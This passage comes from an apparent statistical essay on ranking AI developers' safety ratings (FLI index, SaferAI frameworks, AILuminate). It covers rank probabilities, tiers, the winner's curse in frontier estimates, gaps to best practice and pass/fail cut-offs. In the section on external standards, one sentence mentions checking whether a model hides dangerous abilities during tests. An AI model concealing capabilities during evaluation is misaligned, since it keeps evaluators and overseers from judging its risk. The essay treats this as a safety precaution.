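The same assumptions give the probability that one developer is truly better than another. If the true levels follow a normal distribution, each developer's true level has a posterior distribution (what remains plausible after seeing the scores) centred on its shrunken score. With equal reliability $B$, its variance is $v = B \times \text{SE}^2$, or 0.038 here. The probability that developer $i$ is better than developer $k$ is

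$$\pi_{ik} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tilde\theta_i - \tilde\theta_k}{\sqrt{2v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Developer | Score | Shrunken score | Probability of being better than the next developer down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.58 | 90% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.22 | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.97 | 99% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.32 | 93% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.90 | 51% |
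| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.89 | 78% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.68 | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.51 | 68% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.38 | – |

A developer's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. Z.ai's expected rank is 5.7 and Alibaba Cloud's is 5.8, which describes their positions more accurately than fifth and sixth.

Unlike confidence sets, these figures show how likely a given rank is. Anthropic's range of 1–3 doesn't show that first place is much more likely than third, but the posterior gives it nearly a 90% chance of being first. However, these probabilities are reliable only if the assumed distribution is reasonable. Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, warn that ranges of ranks taken from a posterior often miss the true rank in repeated use and depend on the analyst's choice of prior, the distribution assumed before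 seeing the data. A continuous prior also treats exact ties as impossible. With only nine developers, the data can do little to correct for a poorly chosen prior.

### Tiers instead of ranks

A publisher can also group developers into tiers without ranking those within a tier. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, developed a method for this using a hiring experiment. They had sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies, randomly giving each application a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and recorded how often each company contacted the applicants. They wanted to grade 97 of the companies on racial bias, but each company's estimate was noisy.

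Their method treats each pair of companies as a bet. Ranking the pair correctly earns $\lambda$ points, ranking it the wrong way round loses 1, and declaring a tie earns nothing. Ranking a pair is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Kline and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 1/4, which weights a wrong ranking four times as heavily as a correct one, so the method requires 80% confidence to rank one company above another. With $\lambda = 1$, any probability above 50% would be enough, and almost every company would have its own grade.

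Pairwise bets can contradict one another. In the FLI index, Z.ai has a 79% probability of being better than xAI, and xAI has a 73% probability of being better than DeepSeek. At the 80% threshold, both pairs would be ties, which implies that Z.ai and DeepSeek are also tied, but Z.ai has a 92% probability of being better than DeepSeek. Kline and colleagues resolve such conflicts by choosing the consistent set of grades with the highest total expected payoff.

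The 80% rule produces six tiers from the FLI scores. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have their own, followed by a tier with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI and another with DeepSeek and Mistral. About one of the 36 pairs would be in the wrong order. Requiring 95% confidence leaves three tiers, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, Meta alone in the middle and the other five at the bottom. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret the number of tiers.

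Unlike the tiers of Kline and colleagues, FLI's letter grades have fixed boundaries that don't depend on how noisy the scores are. If OpenAI's true level is 2.28, just below the C+ boundary of 2.3, a new panel with the assumed noise would give it a C+ or better 46% of the time. The tiers also have sharp boundaries, and xAI only narrowly avoids the bottom tier, but those boundaries fall where the evidence for a difference is strongest.

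The 80% rule sorted 97 employers into only three grades. The average gap in contact rates was 3% among companies with the best grade and 24% among those with the worst, so even a few grades could identify large differences. But the grades captured only about 19% of the variation between companies. Kline and colleagues then took each company's industry into account, which produced four grades that captured 47% of the variation, with an expected 5.2% of pairs in the wrong order. This made a company's grade depend partly on how its competitors behaved, an objection that also applies to shrinkage. Adjusting for industry seems acceptable for deciding whom to investigate first, but harder to justify in a published grade that customers will read as a verdict on the company itself.

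Kline and colleagues also print each company's estimated level and an interval beside its grade. This is worth copying because tiers alone don't show how far apart they are. Anthropic's entry would be 2.58, with a 95% interval from 2.20 to 2.96.

### Which output to use

A customer who has to choose one developer, and cares only about this score, should take the one with the highest shrunken score, whether or not its lead is significant. Waiting for a clear difference would not make the decision safer. A company that advertises itself as the safest developer needs a confidence set for its rank that contains only rank 1. Anthropic doesn't have one on these assumptions. A journalist who describes the whole table needs the wider ranges that hold for all nine developers at once.

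A regulator with time to inspect only a few developers would find a list of those that could be among the worst more useful than a ranking. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter studied 52 British fertility clinics and found substantial, significant differences in their live birth rates but great uncertainty about their ranks. They called institutional ranks extremely unreliable, but thought further analysis could help identify the few institutions worth reviewing.

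Tiers are probably best for the general public. English school tables used to include a 95% interval for each school, but Leckie and Goldstein found in *Understanding uncertainty in school league tables* (2011) that the media invariably left the intervals out when they turned the tables into rankings. A newspaper can't turn three tiers into a ranking of nine companies without going back to the scores.

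Researchers who want to combine ratings should get the original scores and the standard errors of the differences between them. They can then apply shrinkage themselves without the risk of shrinking the scores twice. If they also doubt the weights, they can build a confidence set under each reasonable set of weights and report the widest range of ranks.

None of these methods corrects bias. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996), a paper on schools and hospitals, argued that fair comparison requires appropriate measures of institutions' outcomes and starting points, as well as allowance for statistical uncertainty. A hospital with sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is good. AI developers differ in how capable their models are and how many people use them, and FLI's averages don't adjust for either. A rank confidence set for Mistral applies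 to its rank on FLI's scale, so its rank for safety could lie outside that range.

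## Estimating the frontier of best practice

A ranking shows which developers are ahead, but the leader of a weak field may still have poor safety practices. To judge how much any developer could improve, a reader needs to compare it with the frontier, which is the best practice used as a reference point.

The simplest frontier is the top developer's score. A publisher can instead combine the best marks any developer earned on each criterion, or average the scores of a leading group such as the top three. Economists estimate frontiers statistically from data on many firms. A publisher can also disregard developers' current practice and take a standard from another industry, such as nuclear power. For SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, these choices put the frontier between 31% and 100%.

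### SaferAI's peer ceiling

In SaferAI's assessment, Stelling and colleagues take the highest mark that any of the twelve companies received on each of the 65 criteria, then apply their usual weights. They call the result the peer ceiling. It is the score a company would get if its framework matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Highest company | Median company |
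|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 49% | 20% |
| Treatment | 54% | 41% | 21% |
| Identification | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Analysis | 39% | 28% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 34% | 18% |

(The ceiling for treatment should probably be 57%, which is what the published marks and weights give. The correction would raise the overall ceiling by less than a point.)

The identification dimension shows how the calculation works. It has three parts. The best marks for covering known risks are 75% and 50%, which count equally and average 62.5%. Nobody has more than 10% on searching for unknown risks. The best marks on risk modelling combine to 49%. With SaferAI's weights, the ceiling is

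$$0.4 \times 62.5 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 49 \approx 47$$

Some of the best marks come from companies that do badly overall. Cohere comes last, but it has the highest mark, 75%, for giving priority to the most severe and probable risks. Stelling and colleagues regard Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five leading companies in model capabilities, but companies outside this group have the best marks on 16 of the 65 criteria.

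The frontier depends heavily on how finely a publisher divides the framework before picking the best. The frontier is 34% if the publisher picks the best whole company, 37.5% if it picks the best company on each of the four dimensions, and about 43% if it picks the best on each of SaferAI's 13 groups of criteria. It reaches 54% only if the publisher picks separately on all 65 criteria. Part of this increase arises because good provisions are scattered across companies. The rest is luck, because every extra pick is another chance to select a mark that is too high.

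### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose each developer's score is its true level plus noise that averages zero, $s_i = \theta_i + e_i$, and call the truly best developer $k$. The highest score can never be lower than developer $k$'s own score, so on average

$$E\big[\max_i s_i\big] \ge E[s_k] = \theta_k$$

The two sides are equal only if noise never lifts another developer's score above $k$'s. Otherwise the highest score overstates the best true level on average, an error known as the winner's curse.

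The bias is largest when many developers perform about equally well. If $n$ developers are equally good and their noise is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score is too high by $c_n\sigma$ on average. The multiplier $c_n$ is 0.56 for two developers, 1.16 for five and 1.63 for twelve.

Now imagine that SaferAI's twelve companies are truly equal on every criterion, and that each mark has noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. (The 10 points are an assumption, since SaferAI has no independent repeat scores.) The best mark on each criterion will be about 16 points too high. The peer ceiling is a weighted average of these best marks, so its bias is

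$$\sum_{q=1}^{65} w_q \times 1.63 \times 10 \approx 16$$

because the weights $w_q$ add up to one. Averaging normally cancels noise, since some errors are positive and others negative. Here the publisher has already selected the positive errors on each criterion, so averaging 65 of them leaves the bias unchanged. With equal weights, the ceiling would have a standard error of only about 0.7 points, so it would look very precise while being 16 points too high.

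The bias is much smaller if the publisher averages each company's scores before picking the best company. Each company's overall score would have noise of $10/\sqrt{65} \approx 1.2$ points, and the best of twelve such scores would be about 2 points too high. The next table applies the same example to several possible frontiers.

| Frontier | Value for SaferAI's ratings | Upward bias if all twelve were equal |
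|---|---|---|
| Mean of the top three companies | 31% | 1.5 points |
| Top company | 34% | 2 points |
| Best company on each dimension | 37.5% | 4 points |
| Second-best mark on each criterion | 40% | 11 points |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 16 points |
| Full marks on every criterion | 100% | none |

The mean of a top group is less affected by luck than the other frontiers based on companies' scores, but it is too low if one developer is genuinely far ahead. A ceiling built from the second-best mark on each criterion also has some appeal, because at least two companies have matched or exceeded each mark in it. (If two companies tie for the best mark, that mark also counts as the second-best.) On 35 of the 65 criteria, only one company holds the best mark, so this ceiling is much lower than SaferAI's.

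The top score in the AI Safety Index has much less bias. Suppose that Anthropic's true level is 2.66 and OpenAI's is 2.28, their published scores in summer 2026, with the standard error of 0.20 assumed earlier. The difference between their scores has a standard error $a = \sqrt{2} \times 0.20 \approx 0.28$. With a true difference of $\Delta = 0.38$, the higher of the two scores exceeds Anthropic's true level on average by

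$$a\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{a}\right) - \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{a}\right) \approx 0.046 - 0.034 = 0.012$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. Including Google DeepMind adds at most 0.001. The bias is small because FLI's frontier involves a single pick, and the leader is well ahead. It would be 0.11 if Anthropic and OpenAI were truly equal.

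### How well the formula fits SaferAI's marks

If noise of 10 points is about right, the real bias in SaferAI's ceiling is probably smaller than 16 points, because the companies clearly aren't equally good on every criterion. G42 has 90% for having a management risk committee and the next company has 25%, so noise of 10 points would almost never change which company scores highest. The bias arises mainly where several companies are close to the top. Six companies have 75% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model. If they are equally good and were marked again with this much noise, the highest mark would be about 13 points too high on average.

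About 330 of the 780 marks are 0%. If a framework never mentions a practice, a second grader would probably give it zero too, so these marks contain little noise. However, when a practice is absent, a grading error can only raise the mark. Suppose none of the twelve frameworks contains a practice, but for each framework the grader has a 5% chance of reading a vague phrase as worth 10%. The chance that at least one company gets the 10% is 46%, and the ceiling would then include credit for a practice that no company has adopted.

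The marks are also bounded and move in steps of 10 to 25 points, so the noise can't follow a normal distribution. The later consistency review probably removed some noise. But if the reviewers all misread a criterion in the same way, they could have raised every company's mark, and the ceiling would rise by the full amount of their error.

### Correcting for the winner's curse

A correction needs a clear target. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on experiments in which a firm tests several options and adopts the best performer, separate two errors that people often confuse. One is the selected winner's score minus the winner's own true level. The other is the same score minus the true level of whichever candidate is really best. The errors differ by what the firm loses when it picks the wrong candidate, a loss that decision theorists call regret:

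$$\underbrace{(s_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{winner}})}_{\text{bias in the winner's score}} - \underbrace{(s_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{best}})}_{\text{error about the true best}} = \underbrace{\theta_{\text{best}} - \theta_{\text{winner}}}_{\text{regret}}$$

In the FLI example, OpenAI would come first by luck about 9% of the time. On average, the winner's score is 0.046 above the winner's true level but only 0.012 above Anthropic's true level, and the difference, 0.034, is the average regret. The relevant figure for a frontier is 0.012, because a frontier is supposed to represent the true best, while 0.046 is relevant to readers who want to know how good the winning company is.

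The most direct remedy is to have one team of graders choose the best company and a second team score it. The first team's errors affect which company is chosen, but not the second team's score. If twelve companies all deserve 40% on a criterion and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the first team's highest score will average 56%, while the second team's score for the same company will average 40%.

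SaferAI could do this with fairly little work. A second team would regrade only the 65 best marks, with ties between companies broken at random, without seeing the original marks or the reasoning behind them. The new ceiling would be an unbiased estimate of the chosen companies' true levels, but it would be slightly too low for the true best because the first team will sometimes have picked the wrong company. If both teams graded everything, each could score the other's picks and SaferAI could average the two results, a procedure called cross-fitting.

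FLI would gain less by splitting its panel. If only four of the seven reviewers chose the leader, the chance of mistakenly picking OpenAI would rise from 9% to about 16%, and the bias removed would be very small. In simulations with two options and samples of 20 to 100, Berman and colleagues found that no single correction was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting reduced bias best when the options were equal, but the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about 0.7 of the assumed standard deviation of reviewers' grades, close to the 0.8 that Berman and colleagues treat as a large difference, so FLI's top score is probably best left uncorrected.

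Berman and colleagues also test shrinking the scores before picking the highest. This would remove most of the spurious lead if all twelve companies were equal, but they warn that it can make the estimated frontier too low when one company is far better than the rest.

### Confidence intervals for the winner

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a method for estimating the winner's true level that a publisher can use with only one set of scores. The winner's score must have been higher than the runner-up's, so if the errors are independent and normal, it follows a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The estimate is the true level at which the winner's observed score would be the median of this truncated curve.

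For Anthropic, the truncation is at OpenAI's score of 2.28. The correction lowers Anthropic's estimate from 2.66 to 2.65 and widens the 95% interval from 2.27–3.05 to 2.17–3.05. The corrected estimate is much less precise when the top two scores are close. If OpenAI had scored 2.60, Anthropic's corrected estimate would be 2.24, and the interval would run from about 0.2 to 3.0, which is almost useless. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore offer a hybrid method, which keeps the interval from extending far beyond an interval that allows for every candidate at once.

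*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a "zoom correction" that adjusts the interval according to how close the other developers are to the winner. The usual correction for selection widens the interval as though all nine developers could have won. For each possible set of true levels, the zoom correction allots little of the 5% error allowance to developers that would be far behind. As the winner's lead grows, the interval approaches the uncorrected one.

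The simple version of this method, which makes no assumption about how the errors are related, gives Anthropic an interval from 2.11 to 3.14. Treating all nine developers as equal competitors would give 2.11 to 3.21, so the method narrows the interval only at the upper end. The lower end stays the same because more of the other developers would be serious competitors if Anthropic's true level were close to 2.1. The interval is useful for estimating the frontier because Zrnic and Fithian prove that it also covers the level of the true best developer, whoever that is. The same calculation still leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the candidates for the true best.

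Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction gives an interval that contains the winner's true score at least 95% of the time, averaged over all the winners that the noise might have produced. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the interval must be right 95% of the time among only the cases where a particular candidate wins. In the paper's example with normal errors, the zoom correction fell short of this standard, while splitting the data met it but selected worse candidates. The paper's own method adds a little randomness to the choice, so that a close rival sometimes wins in place of the top scorer. It gave shorter intervals than the zoom correction in the same example.

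The weaker guarantee should be enough for estimating a frontier, since it doesn't matter which company supplies the best practice. A claim that names Anthropic because it came first needs the stricter guarantee. A publisher that chose the industry's benchmark partly at random might also struggle to explain to the top scorer why a rival was chosen.

These intervals are less suited to the peer ceiling, which combines 65 winning scores. Intervals wide enough to be right for all 65 at once would be too wide to estimate their average precisely, and calculating them requires standard errors, which SaferAI's scores don't have. Independent regrading avoids both problems.

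### When the observed frontier is too low

Even after correcting for luck, the best observed practice can still fall short of the best possible. All twelve companies score zero on three of SaferAI's criteria, so the peer ceiling for those criteria is also zero. One of the three is a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A company could make this commitment now without new science, but the peer ceiling leaves it out because no company has made it.

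Other low ceilings may reflect real difficulty. Companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed to set and measure an acceptable level of AI risk may not exist yet. They suggest that low governance scores may reflect a problem of adoption, and low analysis scores a problem of innovation. This distinction is useful, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish it. The ceiling for analysis could be 39% because better methods are impossible today, or because no company has tried hard to develop them.

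The ceiling is also lower when the company with the best procedure for some risk does not include that procedure in its framework, because the estimate is then based on a weaker published one. This matters less if the frontier is meant to represent only the best public commitments, which are what SaferAI measures.

The ceiling can also be too high because the best practices of different companies may not work together. The governance ceiling combines G42's management committee, OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, and Anthropic's risk officer and outside trust. A framework could describe all five, but a company that ran them would have to decide who can overrule whom, and might find it harder to hold anyone responsible. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a practice that works at one company may not work at another. They also suggest that companies outside the leading five may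 publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ceiling is therefore more convincing as a target for the commitments in a company's framework than for the practices it could carry out.

### Estimating a production frontier

Economists have long compared hospitals, schools and utilities with a frontier estimated from the best performers. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) asks how much a firm could increase all its outputs if it did as well as some mixture of its peers, without using more inputs. SaferAI records no inputs, such as safety spending, so an example has to treat them as equal. Write $y_{iq}$ for company $i$'s score on dimension $q$. For company $o$, DEA solves

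$$\max_{\varphi,\lambda}\ \varphi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i y_{iq} \ge \varphi\, y_{oq} \ \text{ for every } q, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ describe the mixture of companies, and $\varphi$ is the factor by which company $o$ could raise every score. For Google DeepMind, the best mixture is OpenAI alone. OpenAI scores at least a third higher on all four dimensions and exactly a third higher on analysis (28 to 21), so $\varphi$ is 1.33. The inverse of $\varphi$ is the 0.75 that Google DeepMind received under "benefit of the doubt" weighting, which solves the same problem by weighting the dimensions instead of the companies.

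DEA combines whole companies, so its frontier is more plausible than one made from 65 separate best marks. But it assumes that a company could operate halfway between two others, and it does not account for noise. If noise inflated OpenAI's score of 28 for analysis, DEA would still count 28 as achievable.

Even with perfect scores, the DEA frontier tends to be too low because the best possible practice may be absent from the sample. If twelve companies' true levels were spread evenly at random between zero and a limit of 60, the highest would average about 55. The statisticians Léopold Simar and Paul Wilson proposed a bootstrap to correct this. An analyst treats the estimated frontier as the true one, simulates new samples of companies beneath it, and estimates the frontier again from each sample. The analyst then raises the original estimate by the average amount the new estimates fall below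 it.

The simulation has to draw new performance levels from a smoothed distribution. If it resampled the original twelve companies instead, the leader would appear in 65% of the samples, and all of those would have the same top score. The standard form of the correction also assumes that the scores contain no noise. It raises the estimated frontier, whereas a winner's curse correction lowers it, so applying it to noisy safety ratings could make the error worse.

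Stochastic frontier analysis allows for noise. It models each score as

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + v_i - u_i$$

where $\alpha + \beta x_i$ is the frontier for a developer with resources $x_i$, $v_i$ is noise and $u_i$ is inefficiency, the developer's shortfall from the frontier. Noise can be positive or negative, but $u_i$ can't be negative. In the standard model, inefficiency therefore gives the scores a longer tail below the average than above it, and the method uses this asymmetry to separate the two components.

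The scores in the AI Safety Index are skewed the opposite way, with most of the nine developers bunched near the bottom and a few well above them. Without data on resources, the standard model would estimate zero inefficiency and treat every difference between developers as noise. Its estimated frontier would be the average score, 1.27, which would put Anthropic 1.39 points above the best achievable practice. This is not credible, and it would require noise about four times as large as the standard error assumed earlier. SaferAI's twelve overall scores are skewed in the same direction.

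With only about ten developers, the method can easily fail like this even if its assumptions are correct. If noise and inefficiency had the same scale, roughly 40% of samples of ten would be skewed in the wrong direction by chance. Repeat grading is a better way to estimate noise in safety ratings because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

DEA also needs more than twelve developers. A common rule of thumb is to have at least three times as many firms as inputs and outputs combined, which means 15 firms for one input and SaferAI's four dimensions. Halving the estimation error would take about eight times as many firms. Using the 65 criteria as separate outputs would put all twelve companies on the frontier, including Cohere, because each holds or shares the best mark on at least one criterion.

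### Taking the standard from outside

An external standard avoids the winner's curse because nobody chooses it by comparing noisy scores. It also stays the same when leading developers weaken their commitments, which would lower a frontier based on peers. Stelling and colleagues recorded weaker wording in revised frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind during their study.

SaferAI's criteria already provide such a standard. They follow a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues that draws on other industries. A company would score 100% if it met every criterion to the highest standard. Stelling and colleagues call this an "aspirational benchmark" and do not claim that a company could reach it today. They chose it because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries.

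Other industries may be a poor guide in some respects. Their safety practices developed gradually as they learned from accidents, while Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies may have to prepare for dangers that haven't appeared yet, some of them irreversible. A standard borrowed from aviation could require risk estimates that nobody can make reliably for AI, and omit precautions that only AI needs, such as checking whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities during tests.

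The standard also depends on which experts write it. Three of the six people who wrote SaferAI's study also helped to write the risk management framework behind its criteria. This isn't improper, but a publisher could make the frontier less dependent on one group's views by asking independent experts to set it. The standard could also draw on legislation. SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that future work could align the two. Legal requirements have more authority than a research group's checklist, but they usually set a minimum, which is a low target for a frontier.

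For now, SaferAI's ratings would be most informative if they were compared with two frontiers. A regraded peer ceiling would show what companies have already put in writing, and the external standard would show where even their best provisions combined are weak. This weakness is clearest in Analysis, where the peer ceiling is 39% and probably somewhat inflated by luck.

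## Measuring a developer's gap to best practice

Nobody knows the frontier or a developer's true level exactly, so an estimated gap contains noise from both. If $\hat F$ is the estimated frontier and $s_i$ is the developer's score, the variance of the estimated gap is

$$\text{Var}(\hat F - s_i) = \text{Var}(\hat F) + \text{Var}(s_i) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat F, s_i)$$

A fixed external standard, such as a plain A on FLI's scale, has no noise, so the gap to it has the same standard error as the developer's score, assumed to be 0.20. If best practice is instead defined as another developer's score, and the two errors are independent, the standard error rises to 0.28. The gap to an A is less precise than the assumed 0.20 implies, because that figure leaves out the reviewers' general strictness, which doesn't cancel when a score is compared with a fixed grade.

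### Developers that help to set the frontier

The covariance matters most when a developer's own score is part of the frontier. If the frontier is the top score, which is Anthropic's, then Anthropic's gap is zero, and the formula gives it a variance of $0.04 + 0.04 - 2 \times 0.04 = 0$. The variance is zero because a score can't differ from itself, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic really has the best practice.

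The same problem is harder to see when the frontier averages several developers. The top three FLI scores average 2.32, which gives Google DeepMind a gap of 0.31 with a standard error of only 0.16. But Google DeepMind's own score makes up a third of that frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI alone average 2.47, so the gap to them is 0.46, with a standard error of 0.24. Including Google DeepMind's score adds no information, because it shrinks both the gap and the standard error by a third and leaves the gap at 1.9 standard errors.

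The solution is to compare each developer with a frontier estimated only from the others. Anthropic's gap to its best rival is then -0.38, with a standard error of 0.28. A negative gap means the developer appears to be ahead of all the others. The same method also works for individual criteria. In SaferAI's ratings, for example, G42's gap on having a management risk committee changes from zero to -65 points.

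Subtracting one developer's gap from another's doesn't give the difference between their scores, because each gap is measured against a slightly different frontier. Anthropic's gap is -0.38 and OpenAI's is 0.38, a difference of 0.76, but their scores are only 0.38 apart.

### Differences and ratios

A gap can also be a ratio. Stelling and colleagues describe their peer ceiling of 54% as triple the median score of 18%, which sounds more dramatic than a difference of 36 points. Like the geometric mean, ratios need a scale with a meaningful zero, which FLI's lacks. Meta's score is 50% of Anthropic's. If every grade were worth one point more, so that an F counted as one instead of zero, Meta's score would be 63% of Anthropic's, but the difference would still be 1.34 points.

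Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is small or noisy. Fieller's interval, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, deals with this by testing every possible value of the ratio. If the true ratio of developer $i$'s level to developer $k$'s is $\rho$, then $s_i - \rho s_k$ should be zero apart from noise. With independent errors and equal standard errors, the 95% interval contains every $\rho$ for which

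$$|s_i - \rho s_k| \le 1.96 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + \rho^2}$$

The interval for Meta's score divided by Anthropic's runs from 0.34 to 0.67, which is wide but usable. Anthropic's score is 5.7 times DeepSeek's, with an interval from 3.0 to 34. It is 8.1 times Mistral's, with an interval that starts at 3.6 and has no upper limit, because Mistral's score of 0.33 is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero and could be almost zero. Anthropic scores 2.19 higher than DeepSeek and 2.33 higher than Mistral, and both differences are accurate to within about 0.55. Differences are therefore safer to use than ratios when some developers score near zero.

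### Distance from the true best

The developer with the best score may not be the best developer, so a gap to the top score isn't quite a gap to the best practice in the group. The statistician Jason Hsu developed a method for this, called multiple comparisons with the best. It gives every developer an interval for its distance from the best of the others, and all the intervals are right at once with at least 95% probability. The steps are:

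1. Subtract the developer's score from the best score among the others.
2. Add and subtract a margin $D$.
3. If the whole interval is above zero, extend its lower end to zero. If the whole interval is below zero, extend its upper end to zero.

If the scores have equal standard errors and independent noise, $D = d\sqrt{2}\,\text{SE}$. The multiplier $d$ comes from Dunnett's test, which compares several candidates with a single reference. It is 2.06 for four developers, which gives $D = 0.58$, and 2.38 for nine, which gives $D = 0.67$.

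| Developer | Score | Gap to best rival | Interval, four developers | Interval, nine developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | -0.38 | -0.96 to 0.20 | -1.05 to 0.29 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.38 | -0.20 to 0.96 | -0.29 to 1.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0 to 1.23 | -0.02 to 1.32 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.34 | 0 to 1.92 | 0 to 2.01 |

An interval that starts at zero rules a developer out as the sole best. This rules out Google DeepMind if the calculation covers only these four developers, but not if it covers all nine. The calculation should cover all nine, since these four are in the table only because they scored highest.

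Anthropic can't claim to be the best, but on these assumptions it can claim to be at most 0.29 points behind the best developer, or about one step between grades. The margin of 0.67 is smaller than the 0.88 needed to compare all 36 pairs of developers because the method doesn't compare most pairs, such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

Because of step 3, Meta's interval for the gap starts at zero even though Meta is clearly behind the best developer. A separate calculation for Meta alone, which tests only whether the other eight developers are better, puts Meta at least 0.67 points behind.

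### Passing and failing

A regulator or customer often has to make a decision rather than estimate an interval. Suppose a regulator requires a true safety level of at least 2.0, a C on FLI's scale. One developer meets this requirement with a true level of 2.2, and another falls short at 1.8. The regulator sees only their noisy scores and has to choose a cut-off score for passing.

The obvious cut-off is 2.0 itself. If the developer has the burden of proof, it must show with 95% confidence that it meets the standard, which raises the cut-off by 1.645 standard errors. If the regulator has the burden, it must show with the same confidence that the developer falls short, which lowers the cut-off by the same amount.

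| Standard error | Burden of proof | Cut-off | Sound developer fails | Deficient developer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | On neither | 2.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.20 | On the developer | 2.33 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | On the regulator | 1.67 | 0.4% | 74% |
| 0.10 | On neither | 2.00 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.10 | On the developer | 2.16 | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | On the regulator | 1.84 | under 0.1% | 36% |

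Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires more precise measurement. Getting both error rates down to 5% with a cut-off of 2.0 would require a standard error of 0.12. If reviewers' grades had the standard deviation of 0.53 assumed earlier, that would take about 19 reviewers instead of seven.

The error rates also don't measure what share of the developers that pass are deficient. If four out of five developers are deficient, the cut-off is 2.0 and the standard error is 0.20, about 43% of the developers that pass will be deficient.

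A regulator can set the cut-off by deciding how bad each mistake is. If sound and deficient developers are equally common, and passing a deficient one is $C$ times as costly as failing a sound one, the cheapest cut-off in this example is

$$2.0 + \frac{\text{SE}^2}{0.4}\ln C$$

where 0.4 is the difference between the two true levels. With $C = 10$ and a standard error of 0.20, the cut-off is 2.23. The sound developer then fails 56% of the time and the deficient one passes 1.6% of the time. With a standard error of 0.10, the cut-off is 2.06 and the error rates are 8% and 0.5%. Developers that expect to pass therefore have good reason to want more precise ratings, particularly if the regulator is cautious.

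Mistakes are more likely when a standard depends on a rival's score than when it is fixed. If the rule allows a gap of at most 0.65 to one leading developer, the relevant standard error is 0.28, compared with 0.20 for a fixed standard. A developer that truly meets the standard by 0.2 points then fails 24% of the time instead of 16%. The mistakes are also correlated across developers, because a lucky score for the leader makes the standard stricter for everyone else.

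### AILuminate's reference system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades most systems by comparison with a reference. It sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of AI models judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. The score is the percentage of answers that do. For version 1.0, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set these grades:

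| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

MLCommons bases the reference on "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It takes the two with the lowest violation rates and uses the higher of their two rates, both overall and for each hazard. Using the second-best system makes the reference less dependent on one lucky result and guarantees that at least two accessible systems get a Good or better. The grade is partly circular for those two, since they set the standard. The reference also doesn't represent the frontier of best practice, because it excludes larger and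 closed systems, which may be much safer.

Ratios of small violation rates are noisy. Suppose the reference gives 10 violating answers to 1,000 independent prompts for one hazard, and a new system gives 14. The ratio is 1.4, which is graded Good. If the errors are independent, Fieller's interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.9, so the system could deserve Good, Fair or Poor. Even with 10,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval would run from 1.1 to 1.8 and include both Good and Fair. Giving both systems the same prompts should narrow these intervals somewhat.

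Ghosh and colleagues think mistakes by the automated judges cause more error than the choice of prompts or the randomness of answers. They use the judges' error rates to estimate upper and lower limits for a score, and warn that this range can span several grades. They designed the judging system to miss as few violations as possible, so it flags many safe answers by mistake. They argue that these false flags matter much less for grades because the reference's score has the same bias.

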